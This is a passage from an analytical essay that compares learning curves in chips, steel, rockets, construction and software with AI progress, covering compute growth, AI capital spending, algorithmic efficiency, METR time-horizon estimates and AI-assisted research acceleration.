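With a learning rate of 20% and sales that would grow by 5% a year anyway, costs fall by 1.6% a year if buyers ignore the price and by about 4.4% if the elasticity ε is 2. For transistors, whose learning exponent w was 0.849, an elasticity of only 1 would make costs fall more than six times as fast. The formula stops making sense when w × ε reaches 1, so some other limit, such as the time it takes to build factories, must slow growth before then.

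The number of transistors sold grew faster than their cost fell (log rates of 0.582 and 0.498 a year), so spending on transistors rose by about 9% a year even though each one got 39% cheaper every year. Cheap chips made new products possible, such as home computers and mobile phones, which increased demand for chips.

Early steel behaved in much the same way. Between 1871 and 1885 the price of American rails fell by more than two-thirds, output rose 28-fold, and the value of the rails sold rose almost ninefold, partly because American mills were replacing imports. But in 2000 American mills made only about as much steel as in 1980, though its real price had halved since 1982. Imports met some of the growth in demand, but steel is also a small part of the price of most things made from it. A car contains roughly $1,000 worth of steel and often sells for $45,000 or more, so halving the price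 of steel would make the car about 1% cheaper and increase car sales very little.

### How the five fields score

The entries in this table are rough judgements, because nobody has measured these factors in the same way for all five fields.

| Field | Dependence between parts | Gains from changing size | Growth of output | Research effort | Demand when prices fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | low | large, from shrinking | very fast | 18-fold rise | rises strongly |
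| Software | high in whole programs, low in single algorithms | none | hard to count | large | rises strongly |
| Rockets | high | small | slow until about 2020 | in bursts | rose little before Starlink |
| Construction | high | small, or negative for long spans | slow for homes, fast for the Interstates | low, as most firms are small | rises little |
| Steel | moderate | moderate, from larger furnaces | fast in the 1870s, slow now | in bursts | rose strongly for early rails, little now |

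Semiconductors fit every theory, so they can't show which one is right.

Some algorithms improved as fast as chips, so fast progress doesn't require shrinking parts. Software also supports the theory of design complexity, in which technologies with more interacting parts improve more slowly. A programmer can often replace a sorting method without touching the rest of the program, but whole programs have many interacting parts, and programmers' productivity rose by only 5% to 10% a year before AI tools.

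The production theory fits rockets best. They have about the same learning rate as solar modules but got cheaper more slowly because the total number of launches takes much longer to double. But most of the savings came from new designs rather than practice with old ones, so the number of launches explains only part of the progress.

Construction contradicts the production theory, because Interstate highways and nuclear plants became more expensive as builders rapidly gained experience. Dependence between parts can explain slow progress but not rising costs. Costs can rise only if builders have to accept changes that raise them, as they did when regulators changed the rules for nuclear plants already under construction.

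Steel rails are the closest historical match to chips, but even in their best years they got only 8% cheaper a year, against 39% for transistors. Fast-growing output and eager buyers were not enough to make rails improve as fast as chips. Mills could not make rails a little smaller every year, because a rail has to hold up a train.

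## How much of AI's progress comes from better chips?

Better chips account for about 16% to 25% of the growth in the computation that companies use to train leading AI models. The rest comes from spending more on chips and using a larger share of them for the biggest training runs, but neither can keep growing at the present pace for long. AI spending has been growing by about 70% a year, and at that rate it would exceed all American private investment in 2030. Better algorithms contribute roughly half as much to progress as the extra computation does, but much of that gain may depend on training runs getting bigger.

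### Computation, dollars and algorithms

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The number a company can afford is the number that a dollar buys (P) times the dollars it spends (S). A better algorithm needs fewer operations for the same result, which helps as much as having more of them. Forecasters therefore combine all three in one quantity, effective computation:

E = A × P × S

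where A is algorithmic efficiency. The log rates of A, P and S add up to the log rate of E, so each one's share of that total shows how much it contributed. For example, if a dollar buys twice as many operations and a company spends four times as many dollars, it gets eight times the computation. That is three doublings, one from chips and two from spending, so chips contributed a third.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, puts the growth in training computation for leading language models at fivefold a year (a log rate of 1.61), with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that it has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (a log rate of 0.92), doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Growth may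 have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI's fitted trend has chips improving per dollar by 49% a year (a log rate of 0.40), while its May 2026 newsletter, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, uses about 30% (0.26). Subtracting either log rate from that of chip sales gives the growth due to spending. Any remaining growth in training computation, beyond the growth in chip sales, comes from longer runs and from the biggest runs taking a larger share of all AI chips.

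| Source of growth in training computation | If chips improve 49% a year | If chips improve 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| More computation per dollar | 0.40 (25%) | 0.26 (16%) |
| More dollars spent on AI chips worldwide | 0.52 (32%) | 0.65 (41%) |
| Longer runs and a larger share of all chips | 0.69 (43%) | 0.69 (43%) |
| Total | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The third row is the least certain, because the training trend starts in 2020 and includes few models from after early 2025, when companies were disclosing little. The split between the first two rows is better supported. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, a log rate of 0.53, which is close to the 0.52 in the middle column. The split is similar for the largest AI supercomputers. According to Epoch AI, their performance doubled every nine months while their cost doubled every 13, so about 70% of their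 growth came from spending and 30% from better hardware.

Better chips therefore account for only a minority of the recent growth in AI training computation. If chips had not improved but spending had grown as it did, training computation would still have grown more than threefold a year. If spending had stayed the same and only chips had improved, it would have doubled every 1.7 to 2.6 years instead of every five months. Even the improvement in chips has little to do with Moore's law in its narrow sense, since transistors are hardly getting cheaper and most of the gain comes from how designers use them. Earlier progress under Moore's law was still necessary, because no company could have afforded today's training runs without decades of falling transistor prices.

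*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, counts computation among the inputs with real predictive value because its trends "follow from hardware economics". But hardware economics accounts for at most a quarter of the growth in computation. The rest depends on how much investors and managers decide to spend.

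### Chips matter more for running AI

Companies also need chips to run models after training them, and better hardware contributes more here than in training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Raw capacity is measured in operations per second, but agents also depend heavily on how fast chips move data in and out of memory.

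In logs, capacity to run agents grew by 1.53 and raw capacity by 0.96, a difference of 0.57. If newer chips account for all of that difference and for 0.26 to 0.40 of the raw growth, they supplied 55% to 64% of the growth in capacity to run agents. These figures cover one year, and Epoch expects the pace to slow.

Better hardware explains much less of the fall in the price of a given answer. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, about six times as fast as the cost of computation. Most of the fall must come from better models, and perhaps some from companies accepting lower profits.

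### How long can spending keep growing?

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, which *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) described as nearly three times the level of two years ago. With Oracle and SpaceX included, capital spending had reached an annual rate of $1 trillion by the third quarter, according to *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026).

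These companies now spend nearly all the cash their businesses bring in. The combined free cash flow of Fitzgerald's four companies, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and in the latest quarter it was negative for all but Microsoft. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects in *Financing the AI Buildout* that five large companies will together spend more than their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, so they increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and debt.

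They have also promised to keep spending. At the end of September, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had commitments to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies. That is more than four years of its capital spending at the 2026 rate and over twice its 2025 revenue of about $400 billion.

Revenue from AI is growing quickly, but from a much lower level than spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Google expects servers to last about six years and buildings longer, so each trillion dollars spent adds more than $100 billion a year in depreciation, on top of electricity costs. Customers would have to spend several times as much on AI as they do now to justify even a few more years at the present rate.

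The size of the economy sets a firmer limit. The table below starts from Klein's $1 trillion and assumes spending keeps growing 70% a year, while American GDP grows 5% a year from $32 trillion.

| Year | Capital spending | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 3% |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | 5% |
| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | 8% |
| 2029 | $4.9 trillion | 13% |
| 2030 | $8.4 trillion | 21% |

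Total private investment in the United States, including houses, factories and offices, is about 18% of GDP, and AI spending would pass that level in 2030. Some of the AI spending comes from abroad and pays for data centres abroad, but measuring it against world output, which is about three and a half times US output, would delay this point by less than three years. Only much faster economic growth could delay it for long, and AI would have to cause that growth.

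Spending will probably slow well before 2030. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027, a rise of only about 37%. Van Nieuwerburgh expects $10.3 trillion of investment in the United States between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. That would be more, relative to the economy, than the country spent on any of its canal, railway, electricity, highway or telecoms booms. But spending that grew by 70% a year would use up that sum by 2029 or 2030. To spread it until 2032, companies could raise their spending by only about 10% to 20% a year. The computing power of chips sold would then double every 14 to 23 months, not far from the old pace of Moore's law, instead of every nine months.

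The leading AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the rest of the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch estimated in its May newsletter that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, their share would reach about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the world's spending on AI chips more than doubled every year.

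Progress would continue after a slowdown, because companies that buy the same number of chips each year still add to the number they own, and each new generation is better. But training computation could not keep growing fivefold a year.

### Power, memory and buildings

AI companies also have to build data centres, which depends on industries that improve more slowly than chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computers and a third for the building and its power supply. Construction has a poor record on productivity, but this is less of a problem because new chips do more work per watt. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power roughly quadrupled each year. Each megawatt therefore did about a third more work every year, which cuts the cost of the building per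 unit of computation by 25% a year even if construction productivity doesn't improve.

Builders can also work quickly when customers will pay. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Electricity is harder to expand that fast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. If AI drew 30 gigawatts in mid-2026, and each year computing capacity grew 2.6-fold and computing per watt rose by a third, AI's demand for power would nearly double annually and pass 183 gigawatts in early 2029. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete that much data center capacity by 2032, and running it would take about as much electricity as all American homes use.

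Some of these limits are already visible. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, also points to shortages of power and skilled workers and to opposition from local communities. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to get data quickly, limits how many chips companies can make (Li and Bye 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). When supply can't keep up, some of the extra money goes into higher prices. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, even though the chips were getting better.

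### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

If an old algorithm needs 100 units of computation to reach a certain score and a new one needs 25, the new algorithm is worth a fourfold increase in computation. Researchers can measure such gains by training models with and without a particular change, or by estimating from many published models how the computation needed for a given score has fallen over time. Anson Ho and colleagues used the second method in 2024 and found that the training of language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. That is 2.5-fold a year, a log rate of 0.91, or more than twice the rate for chips.

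*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the assumption behind its own estimate of algorithmic progress. It treats capability, C, as a straight-line function of the logarithm of training computation, F:

C = k × log F + b

If better algorithms only raise b, they have the same effect as multiplying computation by a fixed factor, whatever the size of the training run. If they raise k, the line gets steeper, and that factor grows with the size of the run.

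The most thorough test so far suggests that the gain does grow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models and removed improvements one at a time. Together, the improvements they tested cut the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and a few further techniques brings this to about 76, far below 22,000.

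They then compared the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models have used since about 2018, with the LSTM, which preceded it. To reach a fairly low standard of text prediction, the Transformer needed about an eighth as much computation as the LSTM, and to reach a higher standard it needed a twenty-ninth. Extrapolating to about 10^22 operations, the size of a typical notable training run in 2023, gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A 2022 correction to how companies split computation between larger models and more text multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and the 2022 correction account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, so progress came in bursts, as it did in the algorithms of computer science textbooks.

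The result depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. Gundlach and colleagues also say that better-tuned LSTMs might have done better. Their study stops in 2023, before companies trained models to reason at length, and they cite an estimate that this training was equivalent to another tenfold increase in training computation. Still, the experiments give some direct evidence that algorithms help large runs more, because the gap widened within them.

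The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which algorithms and model sizes are compared. If companies train ever larger Transformers, the Transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year even if nobody invents a better algorithm. A recent Transformer variant is about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every size, so its advantage doesn't grow with scale, and progress by that measure is zero. For very small models, algorithms improved only about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 31% a year, which is slower than Moore's law.

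Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replied in November that this bias is small in the figures that AI companies probably use. The paper asks whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. In its invented example, a company trains a model with 10 units of computation in 2025 and a better one with 30 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 100 units to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain (100/30). To remove the effect of scale, it should train the 2026 algorithms on only 10 units. If the 2025 algorithms would need 25 units to match that result, the true gain at a fixed scale is 2.5-fold.

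The bias is small because the company compares each year's algorithms with the previous year's, not with those of 2012. Any growth in the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs then counts as an effect of more computation. Davidson's invented numbers look reasonable against Gundlach and colleagues' results. Gundlach and colleagues assume that computation grows 4.1-fold a year, so a 63% yearly gain means that the Transformer's advantage grows roughly with the cube root of computation. If a new method depended on scale as strongly, tripling the computation would inflate its measured gain by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.3 in Davidson's example. Most methods seem to depend on scale much less. But Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress and asks them to publish the data.

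The two arguments are compatible. Over a decade, much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress came from using a few good methods in ever larger training runs, but most of the gain measured from one year to the next may come from new methods.

Finding new methods takes computation too. Researchers may miss a method that helps only at large scale unless they run a large test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counters that AI companies may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning larger runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for methods that improve small runs, as university researchers already do. Nobody has tested this at a leading company.

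Effective computation, which includes algorithmic progress, grows at a log rate of about 2.4 to 2.5 a year. Better chips account for 10% to 17% of that growth, algorithms for about a third, and spending and the concentration of chips in large training runs for the rest. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a slowdown in spending would also slow algorithmic progress.

### How AI compares with the other fields

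AI resembles semiconductors in how fast output grows and how buyers respond to lower prices. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows at a log rate of 0.92 a year, compared with 0.58 for cumulative transistor production. Falling prices have led to so many new uses that AI companies' revenue has risen sharply, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply.

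Research effort in AI has grown faster than it ever did for chips. Anthropic's spending on computation, which covers both research and serving customers, is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate it grows 18-fold in about two years, while the number of chip researchers took about 45 years to grow that much. Chip makers could sustain their slower growth for decades, but nobody can sustain fourfold annual growth for that long.

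Engineers can often replace one component of an AI model without redesigning the others, but the gains overlap. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested would have cut computation by a factor of 21.7 if their separate gains had multiplied. Together, they cut it by a factor of 7.9, which is about a third less on a log scale.

The largest difference between AI and chips is that AI companies keep making training runs larger, so each one costs more than the last. Chip makers made transistors smaller, which gave customers more for the same money with each generation. In this respect AI is closer to the blast furnace, which also improved as it grew.

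## Is AI capability itself growing exponentially?

The length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time people take to do them, has grown exponentially since 2019. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that this length doubled about every seven months. Its latest estimate is about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. Both estimates cover only tasks that a computer can mark. Capability in general has no unit, so its growth can't be expressed as a percentage. When OpenAI's researchers hand their own work to AI agents, the agents manage much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. How fast those tasks are getting longer depends on the success rate required of the agents.

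### A quantity without a unit

Steelmakers measure energy use in gigajoules per tonne, and 20 is half of 40, but AI test scores can't be compared this way. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that a growth rate needs a scale on which every step means the same amount and zero means none at all. A student who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but not 50% better. Tests also have a top mark, so scores flatten near 100% however fast the models improve.

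The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around the top mark by combining many tests. It assumes that a model of capability C, taking a test of difficulty D, will score

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and α measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the test's difficulty, and 88% puts it two units above. Going from 27% to 88% therefore counts as a gain of three units, but only because of the choice of σ. Other S-shaped functions can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. The zero is arbitrary too. The index first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7, and after Epoch AI changed the scale it gave the same model 150. A percentage growth rate for such an index means nothing.

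The index has risen in a fairly straight line, while METR's time horizons have curved upwards. Lewis considers these essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes, and METR's formula shows why.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's tasks are self-contained pieces of software work, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into classes, and each comes with a program that marks the result. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. For 29% of the tasks in the 2026 set it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI model then tries every task about six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

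ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, a measures how able the model is, and b measures how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the odds are even and the left side is zero, so

t₅₀ = 2^(a/b)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so b is about 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

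If a rises by the same amount every year, the horizon grows by the same factor every year. A chart of a would then show a straight line, like that of Epoch AI's index, while a chart of t₅₀ would show an exponential. With b at 0.6, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on any given task by about 1.8. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, about 12. Lewis points out that if hours were the true scale of ability, the few months between them would have brought more progress than the whole earlier history of AI. Hours are still a useful unit because people know what an hour of work costs, but an extra hour of horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability.

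Time horizons are also easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can work alone, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. The timings come from people new to the project, so a "two-hour task" is one a newly hired professional could do in two hours. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it solved a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

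### The estimates so far

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues put the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around 50 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, and METR updated them again in November:

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 6.4 months | 3.6-fold |
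| January 2026 | since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | recent | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Growth sped up in about 2024, but the size of the speedup depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 5.4 months with METR's old tasks and 4.3 months after the January revision. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

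The revised set soon became too easy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. The set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

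For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though most of the human times are now estimates. The 3.6-month doubling time matches the pace since 2024 on METR's original tasks. After the January revision, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a sizable share of AI companies' computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

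Tenfold growth a year is close to the growth in effective computation, which has been about 11- to 12-fold a year, so a slowdown in AI spending may slow this trend too.

### Is ten times as long ten times as hard?

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a curve that could bend to fit the data, as long as longer tasks never became easier. Their fullest version also gave each task its own difficulty, because tasks that take people equally long may differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. They fitted each version to four-fifths of the data and scored its predictions for the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. The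 curve predicted better than METR's straight line.

The curve relating task length to difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and almost straight elsewhere. A half-hour task is barely harder for an AI than a three-minute one, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models crossed the flat part between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025. METR's chart therefore probably exaggerates how much they improved in those two years.

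This can't account for the growth that followed. The longest horizon rose from about one hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 3.3 months, in the range where METR's assumption holds up well. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they show that a doubling in one part of the chart can represent a different amount of progress from a doubling in another.

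Cotra sees a different problem with long tasks. A one-hour debugging job can't be split among several people, but a month-long project usually can, and anything that takes years of work has to be. Many long projects may therefore be collections of shorter tasks. If so, an AI that can reliably do two-week tasks might be able to handle projects of almost any size, and its horizon in hours would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

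Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the growth rate less than they affect the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though an error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If people take twice as long as METR thinks on every task, every horizon doubles and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper. Only an error that grows with the length of the task can change the slope. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more of METR's data.

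### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit an S-curve as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, by minimizing the average squared error. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical error was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

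Ge and colleagues measured those misses in minutes, which favours the S-curve. A five-minute miss is small for a model with a three-hour horizon, but it is about as long as GPT-4's whole horizon. The last few models therefore almost entirely determine the fit. On a logarithmic scale, a twofold miss counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. The S-curve also has one more adjustable parameter than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues compared the two only on the data used to fit them.

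An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. In METR's original data, horizons in mid-2025 were around 100 minutes (94 for OpenAI's o3 in April and 109 for xAI's Grok 4 in July), so a curve that was steepest then would have a ceiling of a little over three hours. Opus 4.5 had already passed that, with a horizon of almost five hours on the same tasks. METR published this figure seven weeks before the paper, but the paper does not include it. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper came out, and the working-week horizon reported in November is about 12 times the ceiling.

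Ge and colleagues also had a more elaborate version that multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic abilities and the other for what it gains from training to reason at length before answering. The basic curve was steepest in November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. After that date the reasoning part could at most double, so growth should now be slowing unless somebody finds a third source of progress. METR's November estimate is evidence against this, but five months is a short test, particularly when people have timed so few long tasks.

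The idea behind the two curves still holds even though the fit failed. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first, then by a shrinking percentage as one component after another levels off, and stops growing when the last one does. Exponential growth can continue only if new components keep arriving, as new engines did for aircraft. Ge and colleagues said they were not making a forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. METR objects to fitting an S-curve at all, because tiny differences in the early data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

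### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic marker. Since the autumn of 2026 there have also been figures for ordinary work inside an AI company. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November a second OpenAI report of the same name estimated how often its agents finish delegated tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task. The last two columns below come from putting METR's curve through each month's pair of figures:

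| Month (2026) | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 50 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The agents improved a lot, doing better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. Yet for the same agents doing the same work, the implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew at a pace that would take 19 months to double.

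The 80% figures are much less certain because they extend a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If one October percentage were a point higher and the other a point lower, the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 9 to 25 minutes, while the 50% horizon would stay between about 2 and 2.4 hours. Success also depends on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than such figures suggest.

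### Naam's gap

Naam uses the 80% standard to argue that the famous charts are wrong about real work. Faisal gives Naam's 80% horizons as about nine minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Using Epoch AI's index, Naam estimated that METR's chart would imply roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times the real figures. For AI 2027, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman, the ratios were 114 and 111. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts implied.

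Naam replies to three objections, one of which is that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong measure. An error in the index does become a large multiple when converted into hours, but a factor of 33 is five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's pace, which is a lot for an error in the index to explain. METR's own figure of a fifth of a working week, about 8 hours, is also close to the 9 hours that Naam derived from the index for OpenAI's model.

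Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could matter for Naam's larger ratios, which reach 133 and 177, because they compare those two companies' internal figures with the best model available anywhere in September. It doesn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's figures with an estimate for its own models.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Some tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible for any agent, for instance because the instructions are wrong or a file is missing. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the success rate could never exceed 80%, and the 80% horizon would stay at zero however good the agents became. If we assume that a fifth of the tasks in OpenAI's two bands are impossible and exclude them, the implied 80% horizon for October rises from 16 to 44 minutes, and its doubling time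 falls from 19 months to six. Most of the gap in level remains, at about twelvefold, but most of the evidence for slow growth disappears. Nobody has published the actual share of impossible tasks.

Part of the remaining gap may arise because OpenAI and METR measure hours differently. METR times newcomers, who have to work out how a project fits together. If OpenAI's estimates of human effort assume its own researchers, who know their code, a task it counts as one hour might take METR's contractors a whole morning. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program marks it. Naam's point that METR's hours are not equivalent to hours of office work is therefore well supported. The claim that AI is improving much more slowly at real work has weaker support, since it depends on a few months of data and on the 80% threshold.

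### Work that a computer can't mark

Time horizons vary widely between kinds of work, but their growth rates vary less. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates, which puts them about two years behind if they double every four months. Self-driving was slowest, at 0.6 doublings a year, but that is still a 52% annual gain, compared with 41% for Moore's law.

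All of these fields had a test with a definite result. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed faster progress were mostly about programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that AI progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

In its November update, METR tried to look at such work. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 made some progress on the design task, reaching "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar"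 a year earlier.

Two grades a year apart are compatible with a straight line, an exponential or an S-curve. METR has only a few hard-to-verify tasks, and one of its researchers, Matt Putz, expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. The exponential is well supported for software tasks with a definite right answer, measured in the hours people need for them. Nobody yet has enough measurements to establish a trend for choosing a research direction or judging an argument.

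## Does it matter that AI can help improve itself?

Unlike steel or rockets, AI can do research on how to improve itself, which is the strongest reason to doubt that their slow progress is a good guide to AI. AI already speeds up its own development. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of help from AI. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each improvement would have to lead to at least as much further improvement. Published estimates suggest that this feedback loop is still too weak and would have to be 1.7 to ten times as strong.

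Some people expect it to become strong enough soon. In *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028.

### Computers that design computers

Computing has had a feedback loop of this kind for decades, because engineers design each generation of computers with software that runs on the previous one. In the early 1970s engineers drew chip layouts by hand, and Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. By the 1990s designers mostly described what a circuit should do, and software worked out the details.

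Using better computers to design chips did not speed up chip progress. Transistor density kept doubling about every two years, and Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as it had earlier. If better computers had been enough to sustain the pace, the number of researchers could have stayed the same. Design software probably did keep Moore's law going for longer.

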